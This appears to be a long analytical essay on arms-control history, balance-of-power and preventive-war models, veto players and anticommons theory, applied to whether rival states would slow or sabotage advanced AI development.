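The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was much less ambitious. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, where the public feared the fallout and distant instruments could detect an explosion. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections. The signatories moved their tests underground, while France, which never signed, tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Well over half of the more than 2,000 explosions mentioned in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026)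 took place after 1963. The treaty, which is still in force, greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of new warheads.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the best example of rivals stopping a technology because it endangered their stalemate. A state that could shoot down incoming missiles might attack first and survive the retaliation. The Moscow Times (2026) describes the treaty as establishing that neither side should be able to protect itself fully from retaliation. Each side could defend two sites, and after 1974 only one, with no more than a hundred interceptors. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but closed the system within months of completing it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, citing the danger of missiles from smaller states. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new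 Russian weapons, including a glider built to evade missile defences, as a response to that withdrawal.

The superpowers limited their defences but kept adding warheads. A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but let each missile carry as many warheads as it could hold. According to IPS News, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 12,000 warheads in 1970 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Large reductions began only as the rivalry faded, so they are better evidence of the effects of improving relations than of a stalemate. According to The Moscow Times, a 1987 treaty eliminated intermediate-range weapons, and START I in 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, after which the combined arsenals shrank by about a third within several years.

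The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and still in force, banned an entire class of weapons but has never provided for routine inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992.

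### What is left in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

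Several weaker restraints survive. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 still prohibits nuclear weapons in space, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, is also in force, but the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that its review process "is becoming irrelevant". American and Russian officials still use round-the-clock risk-reduction centres and notify each other before certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

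The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear tests, has 188 signatories but has never formally taken effect because nine key states have not ratified it. Its monitoring network works anyway, and the Arms Control Association says no state is openly violating the ban. The United States accuses China of conducting a very small test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

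Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not agree on any limits. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has more than 600 warheads and wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make large cuts before it accepts any limits itself. The difficulty resembles that of 1946, but now China is the country unwilling to let a treaty make its inferiority permanent.

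### Why some limits lasted

The limits that worked covered things outsiders could detect. Nobody could hide a battleship under construction, the large radars of a missile defence system showed up in satellite photographs, and a nuclear test in the atmosphere scattered radioactive dust across borders. A biological weapons laboratory, by contrast, can look like a vaccine factory. The present dispute about nuclear testing concerns explosions so small that the monitoring network may miss them.

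Only a few governments had to agree on these limits. Five signed the Washington treaty, three negotiated the Partial Test Ban and two made the missile defence treaty. The last of these broke down over countries that had never been parties to it. The superpowers also found it easier to restrain others than themselves. They worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, at the height of their own arms race, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

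The idea that rivals give up whatever threatens their balance fits these cases less well. It fits missile defence, but the Partial Test Ban came mainly from worries about fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the naval powers wanted to save money. Missiles with several warheads are a clear counterexample. They made a first strike on the other side's silos more tempting, but the rivals did not give them up, even though only two countries had them in the early 1970s. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the United States did not want to give up its lead. A 1993 treaty to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles never took effect.

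Perhaps governments mostly gave up weapons they did not badly want. American advisers considered germ weapons of little use to a country that had nuclear weapons, and the missile defences of the 1970s worked poorly. Five or six cases are too few to distinguish this explanation from the others. If it is right, the treaties are weak evidence that evenly matched rivals would hold back a technology they all expected to be decisive.

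Even the most successful limits restricted only the building, testing or deployment of particular weapons, and did not restrict most of the research behind them. While the missile defence treaty was in force, the United States spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 programme to shoot down missiles. Some of that money went to research on space-based weapons that the treaty did not allow the country to deploy.

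## When a balance of power is stable, and why fast growth upsets it

The cold war balance had two great powers, while the European balance before it usually had about five. Political scientists disagree about which is safer, but most agree on how a balance works. A state that grows strong enough to threaten its neighbours gives them a common interest in stopping it, so they ally against it until the danger has passed. Hume argued in a 1752 essay that the ancient Greeks already understood this. The usual modern example is France, which fought seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 and lost to the last two.

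Balancing often comes late and sometimes fails. Each threatened state would prefer the others to do the fighting. A weak state next to a strong one may also be safer joining it, as many German states joined Napoleon in 1806. In ancient China, the state of Qin broke up its rivals' alliances with bribes and separate offers, and by 221 BCE it had conquered all six rivals.

Advanced actors could also contain a leader by blocking its projects instead of going to war, and this would directly slow technological progress.

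### Two powers or several

Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that war becomes less likely as the number of powers rises. One reason they gave was that having more rivals divides a power's attention. One of two powers can watch its only rival constantly, whereas one of five can give each of its four rivals only about a quarter of its attention, which may be too little to sustain a serious quarrel. They also expected arms races to weaken. When one of two powers builds weapons, the other has to assume that it will face all of them, but with four powers, each of the other three might expect to face only a third.

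Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year and again in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He thought several powers were more likely than two to blunder into war, because each could hope another would deal with an aggressor, and because a reckless ally could drag its partners into a fight. In his view, each of two superpowers knows whom to fear and cannot leave an aggressor for anyone else to deal with.

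History provides little evidence for choosing between them. The cold war is the only modern case of two powers far ahead of the rest, and nuclear weapons may explain its peace better than the number of powers does.

If Waltz is right that a balance is safest with two powers, those two could also have the strongest reason to keep inventing. A state with several possible allies can restore a balance by signing a treaty, which requires no research. Two superpowers gain little from allies, so each has to offset the other's strength with its own spending. In the cold war, much of that spending went to laboratories.

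### Three states that cannot eliminate one another

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) works out when a state can survive among others that would absorb it if they could. In the model, total resources are fixed, and any coalition holding more than half of them can defeat everyone else. Leaders want as many resources as possible but put their own survival first, and nobody can enforce a promise.

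Two states are safe in this model only if they are exactly equal. At 51 to 49, the larger one eliminates the smaller.

Three states are much safer. Suppose A has 40 units of resources, B has 35 and C has 25, so that any two can defeat the third. A and B consider dividing up C. Once C is gone, whichever of them has more than 50 can eliminate the other, so the only division that both would survive is 50 each. C can forestall the attack by giving A 10 units, so that A has 50, B has 35 and C has 15. A then has everything it could safely have gained from the attack, without having to trust B. If B and C threaten A instead, A can save itself by giving 15 units to B.

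A state is protected only if others need it to win. Each of these three states can turn a losing side into a winning one. In a group of four states with 30, 30, 30 and 10, the smallest cannot do this, because two large states win without it and one large state still loses with it. The three large states can divide it equally and be as safe as before.

When state A holds exactly half of the resources, it cannot defeat B and C together, and they cannot defeat it. Neither B nor C will help A gain more, because A would then hold more than half and could eliminate its helper too. A has no reason to join an attack that leaves it with the same half. The division of resources therefore stops changing, and the stalemate is complete.

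In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It is also "resource stable" if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. Even a small difference in growth can be enough to upset the balance. If A starts with exactly half and grows by 3% in a year while B and C grow by 2%, A ends with slightly more than half and can eliminate both. B and C would have to stop A before it reached half, so growth could make C's otherwise sensible gift fatal.

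### Three agents whose wealth is their power

In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studied a harsher world in which any coalition can always rob a less powerful one without losing anything. In the simplest version, wealth is the only source of power. Agents who neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it.

A *stable set* is a list of divisions that meets two conditions. No division on the list can replace another on the list, because the agents who would gain from the change are not richer in total than those who would lose. Any division that is off the list can give way to one that is on it. For three agents with a total wealth of 1, the stable divisions are these, in any order:

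- 1, 0, 0
- 1/2, 1/2, 0
- 1/2, 1/4, 1/4

When one agent owns everything, no other agent has the power to take any of it. When two agents each own half, they are tied, and a third agent that owns nothing cannot break the tie.

In the last division, all three agents survive with unequal wealth. The richest has twice as much as either of the others, so it could rob one of them if the other did not intervene. It would then have more than half the wealth and could rob the remaining agent too. That agent can foresee this, so it defends the first, and their combined wealth exactly matches the richest agent's. The two poorer agents cannot rob each other because they are also tied.

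If three agents each hold a third of the resources, the balance is unstable, because any two can rob the third and end up with half each. Neither of them can then rob the other. Four agents with a quarter each are stable. If three of them robbed the fourth and shared the proceeds equally, each would have a third, and two of them would then rob the remaining one. None of the three can be sure of being one of those two, so they leave the fourth alone. Being roughly matched therefore does not guarantee a stalemate, and adding or removing one equal competitor can decide whether there is one.

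Suppose A holds 50, B 35 and C 15. This division is stable in Niou and Ordeshook's model, because an attacker needs more than half of the total to win. In Jordan's model, B takes C's 15, because A loses nothing and stays out. Weak actors are therefore much safer if bystanders will intervene on their behalf.

Both results also rely on actors refusing to join allies who will later turn on them. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, cast doubt on this with a model of three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office. Chance partly decides who wins each fight. In their model, two members may join forces against the third even though both foresee that they will fight each other afterwards. Two may also fight while the third watches. When the outcome of the next fight is uncertain, fear of it protects weak actors less reliably.

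### Why a declining actor may attack

Growth also makes peaceful agreements harder to rely on. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is destructive, there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational leaders might miss it because each side hides its strength or bluffs about its willingness to fight. They might also find it but be unable to rely on it, because nobody can force a state that grows stronger to keep its earlier promises.

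Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives this a general form. Two actors divide a prize worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, each values next period's prize at 90% of today's, and the whole future stream, B, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Either can fight for the entire stream, but fighting destroys some fraction of it. Actor 1 is rising and actor 2 is declining. Actor 2 attacks now if

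M₂(now) > 1 + 0.9 × [B − M₁(next)]

Here M₂(now) is what actor 2 can expect from fighting immediately, and M₁(next) is what actor 1 can expect from fighting one period later. The 1 on the right is all of today's prize, which is the most actor 1 can hand over at once. The expression in brackets is the most actor 1 can credibly promise for later, because it would rather fight than accept less than M₁(next).

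Suppose the prize is worth 10, fighting destroys 10% of it, and each actor's chance of winning equals its share of power. Actor 2 now has 50% of the power, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 to it.

If actor 2's share is about to fall to 20%, actor 1 can soon expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 10, or 7.2, from a war. That leaves at most 2.8 for actor 2, which is worth 2.52 today. Even if actor 2 also gets all of today's prize, peace is worth only 3.52 to it, which is less than it expects from a war now, so it attacks.

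If actor 2's share is about to fall only to 45%, actor 1 will be able to expect 4.95. That leaves up to 5.05 for actor 2, worth about 4.55 today. The best peaceful offer to actor 2 is then about 5.55, so it prefers to settle.

In the fast case, actor 2 attacks if fighting would destroy less than about 18% of the prize, but in the slow case it would not attack even if fighting destroyed nothing. In Fearon's version, the cost of war is a single loss, c, to the declining side, which attacks if 0.9p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − 0.9)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later. The left side is 0.22 if the declining side's chance of winning falls to 20%, and −0.005 if it falls to 45%. Since c cannot be negative, the declining side again has no reason to attack in the slow case.

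Neither actor in these examples is mistaken about the other's strength, and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, and need not expect its rival to attack later. He cites German leaders in 1914, who risked a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Even if it never attacked, Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and the German leaders thought this might break up their Austrian ally.

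Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem. Their objection matters a great deal for sabotage, because the calculation above assumes that victory permanently settles who gets the prize. Destroying a data centre might delay a rival by six months, after which the rival would be rising again and more hostile. An attack that only delays a rival is worth much less than 4.5.

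### The speed limit

Whether a declining actor has reason to attack depends on how far power shifts between one opportunity to respond and the next. If its power falls from 50% to 20% over six periods, five points in each, it never has reason to attack at a discount factor of 0.9, so the rising actor can safely gain the thirty points at that pace.

Rivals therefore have a reason to stop fast, uneven progress and to tolerate progress that is slow or shared. If each knows this about the others, the result is something like a speed limit, although nobody has passed a law or signed a treaty. Powell's inequality shows how strict the limit would be for two actors that start level:

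| Part of the prize that fighting destroys | A declining actor attacks if its share will fall in one period from 50% to below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | it never attacks |

The limit may work without any attacks. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who treat the shift in power as something a state chooses, for example by starting a nuclear programme. If its rival can see the programme and would attack to stop it, the state does better not to start. Deterrence of this kind leaves almost no evidence because the projects never begin, and observers could easily mistake their absence for a lack of interest or money.

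The limit restrains changes in shares of power, and absolute progress can be very fast without changing them. Suppose that power is proportional to resources and that two competitors start level. If one's resources quadruple while the other's stay the same, the other's share falls to 20%. If one's resources grow about twelvefold and the other's grow tenfold, the other's share falls only to 45%. Under Powell's inequality, neither actor in the second case has a reason to attack, although their world would be changing enormously. This is a serious weakness in the argument that rivalry slows technology, because if everyone accelerates together, both the balance of power and the acceleration can continue.

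Faster growth makes it harder for rivals to stay evenly matched, though. If two actors' capabilities double every year and one is three months ahead, the leader has about 54% of their combined capability. If their capabilities instead double every month and the gap stays at three months, the leader has about 89%. Recursive self-improvement could have this effect, which is the main reason to expect rivals who tolerated each other's ordinary research to object when AI systems take over that research.

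Sudden jumps in power are dangerous for a related reason. Powell considers territory that makes its owner stronger, such as a mountain pass. If each concession shifts power only a little, the two sides can keep bargaining without going to war. If one concession would shift power a lot, they may fight over it, even if the territory is small. An AI capability that abruptly made a rival's defences useless would cause a similar jump in power. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument in this way and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war while one state is approaching superintelligence.

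### What breaks the argument

**Hidden progress** removes the warning that the limit depends on. A declining actor cannot stop a rival's advance if it learns of it only afterwards, and rivals who expect to be attacked for visible progress have strong reason to hide it. Revealing strength can also put an actor at a disadvantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japanese leaders knew from good intelligence that Russia was weaker in the Far East than most Europeans believed. Fearon points out that simply announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, and that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

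Secrecy also leads to attacks on rivals over progress they have not made. Debs and Monteiro present the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive war against a nuclear programme that Saddam Hussein turned out not to have. A rival that is unsure how fast others are advancing may attack even those that have kept their progress slow.

**Easy copying** makes the limit unnecessary, because a follower that can quickly reproduce an invention loses little of its share. The rising actor may even want its rivals to copy. In Fearon's model, it can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes its rivals' motive to attack. He interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain too, in the same way. Sharing AI models or computing power could serve this purpose without slowing progress,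 but only if rivals have the copy before the leader can use its advantage to win.

**The more destructive an attack would be**, the higher the limit, until it restrains nobody. In the table, a war that destroys 30% of the prize is not worth fighting over any decline, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. This probably helps explain why the United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly. According to Political Violence at a Glance, research by Debs and Monteiro is similarly reassuring about the risk of an American preventive war against China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Sabotage would be less destructive than war if it worked and did not lead to one, and much of the later debate about deterrence between AI powers is about whether those two conditions hold.

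When a project has several rivals, each has less reason to attack it, because the one that sabotages it uses its own resources and faces the retaliation, while all the others benefit. Each may wait for another to act, a problem Waltz worried about in multipolar worlds, and the project may succeed in the meantime.

Even without a shift in power, a state may fight because deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat, as Powell notes. In the example above, if power is split equally and war destroys 10% of the prize, fighting is worth 4.5 to each side. Peace is worth 5 if it is free, but only 4.4 if each side has to spend 6% of the whole prize in every period on defence. Rivals therefore have a reason to end a stalemate that depends on a constant, expensive race to keep up.

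### When attack is easier than defence

Whether a balance of power is stable depends on how well attacks work. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis analysed how even states that want only to be safe can threaten one another. Weapons that protect one state can endanger another, which arms in response and leaves both less secure. The problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. If defence is easier and each side can see that the other's weapons are defensive, both can feel safe.

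Powell shows that an advantage from striking first can cause war in the same way as a rapid decline in power. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, so waiting itself shifts power to the rival. Suppose each of two equal actors has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks and a 30% chance if the other does. If both care enough about the future, no peaceful division will hold unless fighting destroys at least 29% of the prize. If fighting destroys less than that, each has reason to attack even if neither is growing, so the speed of progress hardly matters.

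Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused war on its own. European leaders believed strongly in that advantage in July 1914, but their countries had already had the same weapons while at peace. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. He also points out that weapons that make total victory more likely also make total defeat more likely, which could make cautious states less willing to fight.

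The political scientist Van Evera tested the theory on three historical cases and concluded that the perceived balance affects the risk of war even more than the real one. He also counts alliances as part of the balance, along with weapons, geography and social structure. A group of actors could therefore make attack harder by promising to defend one another, without inventing anything.

The balance can also shift simply because both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model an invasion across a front with ten points of attack. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, while the defender, not knowing where the attack will come, spreads its forces evenly. To break through at any point, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there, and only one unit of force fits at each point. If both sides have one unit in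 total, 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through again, and with five each, none do, because the defender can then hold every point.

In their model of cyberattacks, more investment by both sides also helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Attackers look for software flaws that the defenders have not yet found and repaired. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

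Garfinkel and Dafoe treat advances in AI as scaling up the efforts of both attackers and defenders, since AI can find more software flaws and control more drones. Defenders eventually gain the advantage only if the number of weak points is limited. New software keeps adding flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is unlikely to follow the same pattern.

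The middle of such a transition may be the worst part. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces can keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. They do worst in between, where deterrence requires large arsenals and any wars are also large. Such arsenals would also give both states a strong reason to spend on weapons research.

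Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offence-defence balance depends on the objective and on who is fighting, so there is no single balance. AI projects can therefore be easy to attack while the actors behind them are hard to destroy, and a stalemate requires both. If cyberdefence follows their model, AI projects could be easiest to sabotage at moderate levels of investment and become much harder to sabotage as defenders find the remaining flaws. Rivals would then lose their easiest way to enforce the limit just when faster AI research made them most want to enforce it.

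## Who blocks an invention: models of vetoes and vested interests

Ministries block technologies by refusing permits, patent owners by refusing licences, and trades by lobbying for protection when their skills are losing value. These methods are more common than sabotage, and economists and political scientists have studied them for decades. In some of their models, change slows because many actors can refuse it, and in others because the people in charge no longer fear their rivals.

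### Old interests

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the broadest account in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He started from the problem that people often fail to act on a common interest. If a lobby wins something for a whole industry, firms that paid nothing benefit too, so each firm would rather let the others pay. Small groups overcome this more easily because everyone can see who is not contributing.

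*Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007) describes how Olson applied this reasoning to economic growth. Growth benefits nearly everyone, so a lobby that campaigns for it bears all the costs of the campaign but receives only a small part of the gain. A lobby that wins a subsidy, or a ban on a competing product, keeps most of the gain and spreads the cost over everyone else. Suppose a group earns 1% of national income and a restriction would bring it $1 million. The group bears only 1% of any wider damage, so it profits unless the restriction costs the country more than $100 million.

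Such groups take years to organise, so they accumulate in countries with a long peace and fixed borders, and Olson expected them to slow the adoption of new technology. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) quotes his observation that coalitions also decide more slowly than their members do, because they have so much to bargain over. War and revolution can remove the groups. Olson's best-known examples were West Germany and Japan, which grew very fast after total defeat, while Britain kept its old institutions and grew slowly.

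Olson tested the idea on the American states, counting the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more union members and slower income growth. But the southern states were also poorer, and poor regions often catch up for other reasons. Heckelman reviewed more than fifty works on the theory and found it "generally but certainly not universally supported". Heckelman also notes that only a handful of studies directly tested whether stable societies gather more interest groups, although the rest of the theory depends on this step.

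A stalemate between advanced actors would be such a stable world, with fixed borders and nobody defeated. If it lasted for generations, vested interests could build up inside each actor even if no actor blocked another. But among the actors themselves, the incentive to block is weaker. If there are five of equal size, each bears a fifth of any worldwide loss, so an actor profits from blocking a useful technology only if the total loss is less than five times its own gain. A few great powers therefore have less financial reason than hundreds of lobbies to block a technology, though they may still block it out of fear.

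### Vetoes, and what happens without agreement

Olson's groups work through pressure, but some actors have a formal right to refuse a change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "veto player" for any actor who must agree before a change can happen, such as a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition.

Suppose two governments must agree on how much of some risky research to allow, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the present level is 4. The first government's ideal is 6, so it will accept anything between 4 and 8, because all those levels are closer to 6 than the present one is. The second government's ideal is 9, so it will accept anything above 4. They can therefore agree on any level between 4 and 8.

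Adding a third government whose ideal is 7 changes nothing, since it accepts everything that the other two accept. Adding one whose ideal is 5 narrows the range to between 4 and 6. Adding one whose ideal is 2 keeps the level at 4, because it will accept only a reduction and the others will accept only an increase.

The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart they are. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis says existing players "absorb" a new one whose position lies between theirs. Ten rivals with similar aims could be easier to satisfy than two with opposite ones. Change is also harder when each player is internally united. When the range of acceptable changes is small, only small changes can happen. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's plan to overhaul American health care failed while modest reforms passed later.

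He uses the European Union as an example of removing vetoes. Until the Single European Act of 1987, the member governments normally decided unanimously, so each had a veto. The act let a large majority decide many matters, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

Players can sometimes get around a veto. When the French president François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a hostile parliamentary majority, the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. Tsebelis also argues that policy deadlock makes governments, and sometimes whole regimes, less stable. A stalemate that rests on vetoes could fail in the same way if a frustrated actor removes the veto instead of dropping its proposal.

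A veto preserves whatever happens without an agreement. Tsebelis calls this the "default solution" and notes that it may differ from the present state of affairs. If a veto blocks a new law, the old law usually stays in force, but research usually continues unless there is an agreement to stop it. A veto over a new factory therefore slows technology, while a veto over a treaty to restrain technology lets it continue. In 1946, the Soviet government rejected Baruch's plan for atomic energy, which left both sides free to build bombs. Adding veto players slows technology only when developing it requires their consent, and speeds it up when restraining it requires their consent.

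Vetoes inside a state might also help it reassure its rivals. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view that countries with more veto players find it easier to commit to a policy and harder to adapt. This could make the preventive attacks in Fearon's and Powell's models less likely, since rivals would find it easier to trust a rising state that could not easily change its policy.

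### When every owner charges a toll

People can block something without meaning to. In the 1990s, many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. In a 1998 article, the legal scholar Michael Heller explained that anyone who wanted to use a shop needed the agreement of several bodies, each of which could refuse. He called this an *anticommons*, in which a resource lies idle because too many people may keep others out. It is the opposite of a commons, such as an open pasture, which people overuse because nobody may keep others out. According to *Common Interest Tragedies*, the term had previously described an imaginary system in which everyone could stop everyone else from using something.

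Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modeled the idea in *Symmetric Tragedies*. In their model, drivers who want to park in a lot beside a village must buy a green permit from one person and a red permit from another, and each seller sets a price independently.

In the simplest version, the share of possible users who pay is

Q = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

where N is the number of permit holders and each p is one holder's price. Serving a user costs nothing. If a holder raises her price by a tiny amount, she earns that amount from each remaining user, a gain in proportion to Q. She also loses her price from the users who leave, a loss in proportion to p. It pays to keep raising the price until the two are equal, at p = Q. Every holder reasons in the same way, so every price equals Q and the total price is N × Q. Substituting this into the first equation gives Q = 1 − NQ, or

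Q = 1/(N + 1)

| Holders | Price each one charges | Total price | Share of users served | Holders' joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.08 |

The holders hurt themselves as well as the users. Five holders together earn little more than half of what one would earn alone, because each considers only her own loss when a user leaves, even though that user stops paying all five.

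A merger fixes this because a single owner takes the whole loss into account. A contract also fixes it. If the five holders agree to charge 1/10 each, the total price falls from 5/6 to 1/2, three times as many people use the resource, and each holder earns 80% more. Part of the loss remains, because half of the possible users still go without. Some exclusion is useful in a crowded car park, and Buchanan and Yoon treat single ownership as efficient there. But an idea does not get crowded, so any price wastes some of its value. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls single ownership a misleading solution for knowledge.

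In this model, a merger doesn't raise the merging holders' joint income unless nearly all the holders join. If two of the five merge, their joint income falls from 0.056 to 0.04, because the other three respond by raising their prices. If four merge, their joint income stays the same, while the fifth earns four times as much as before. Each holder would therefore prefer to stay out while the others merge, which may be why outside pressure often helps. In 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, the government pushed the owners of the competing Wright and Curtiss aircraft patents into a shared pool.

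It is doubtful that the anticommons slows research much in practice. Heller and the patent scholar Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that patents on basic biomedical discoveries could stifle drug development. A few years later, John Walsh and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found hardly any projects that patents on research tools had stopped. Companies bought licences, invented around the patents or quietly ignored them.

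Advanced actors would probably be harder to deal with than the permit sellers, who want users. A rival may want none, and a single holder who refuses at any price reduces use to zero. Buchanan and Yoon warn at the end of their paper that a "genuine zealot" may not care about compensation. Even a government without such zeal could refuse any price if it expected an invention to threaten its survival.

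### Rulers who fear their own inventors

Rulers sometimes refuse inventions that would make them richer. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that they do this because some inventions could remove them from power. A ruler can tax a growing economy and use the money to compensate others who lose from the change, so their losses don't explain his refusal. But nobody can credibly promise to compensate him for losing power, because he could no longer enforce the promise.

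New technology can weaken a ruler by enriching a class of people who then compete for power, or by making unrest harder to predict. A ruler with limited troops can concentrate them in the few provinces he knows to be dangerous, but when new industries change who wins and who loses, he has to spread them thinly over the whole country.

In the model, a ruler can adopt a technology that costs nothing and multiplies output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace him. His chance of staying in power is

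- 1/2 + µ if he adopts it
- 1/2 + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks it

Here µ is the ruler's advantage over challengers, which is γ times as large if nothing changes. The last term appears because citizens want the extra output and a challenger would give it to them. Neither chance can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The ruler adopts the technology if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second, because staying in power is worth α times as much in the richer economy.

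Suppose the technology raises output by 20% and γ is 3:

| Ruler's advantage, µ | Stays if he adopts | Stays if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | adopts |

The weak ruler adopts the technology because the citizens would probably throw him out for refusing, and the secure ruler adopts it because nothing can dislodge him. Only the ruler in the middle, who is fairly safe as long as nothing changes, has reason to block it. With these numbers, he blocks whenever µ is between about 0.17 and 0.33. More generally, as long as neither chance has reached its limit, he blocks if γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2µ).

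The condition is harder to meet when the technology is more useful. At µ = 0.2, the ruler refuses improvements of up to about 23% and accepts larger ones. He would take a 30% risk of losing everything in return for doubled output, because he cares only about his average income. Real rulers are probably more cautious, but the model suggests that superintelligence would be hard to refuse if it greatly raised output.

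Acemoglu and Robinson also show that rulers block more when holding power brings them income that does not depend on technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it raises the gains from new industry.

A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive to a ruler. Suppose the ruler with µ = 0.2 has a 60% chance of escaping conquest if he adopts the technology and a 50% chance if he blocks it. Adopting is then worth 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.50, and blocking is worth 0.90 × 0.5, or 0.45. He therefore adopts the technology, which he would have blocked without the threat.

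### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson's clearest case is nineteenth-century Russia. Under Nicholas I (reigned 1825–1855), the government held back industry and built hardly any railways, because officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that trains would help them move around. Defeat in the Crimean War led the government to reverse this policy, and Alexander II built railways, freed the serfs and reformed the courts. Industry grew quickly, but as officials had feared, so did unrest, which led to the revolution of 1905.

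Austria was similar. Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the state became friendlier to industry only after the revolution of 1848. In Britain, by contrast, the landowners who controlled Parliament did not resist the industrial revolution. The House of Lords protected their position, many of them had money in trade, and they gave up power gradually over a century. Prussia's landowners opposed factories in the east until the mid-1800s, then formed an alliance with industrialists that kept them in power. Japan began to industrialise after American warships arrived in 1853.

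Industrial output per person grew much more in Germany than in Austria-Hungary or Russia. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32, and Russia from 6 to 20.

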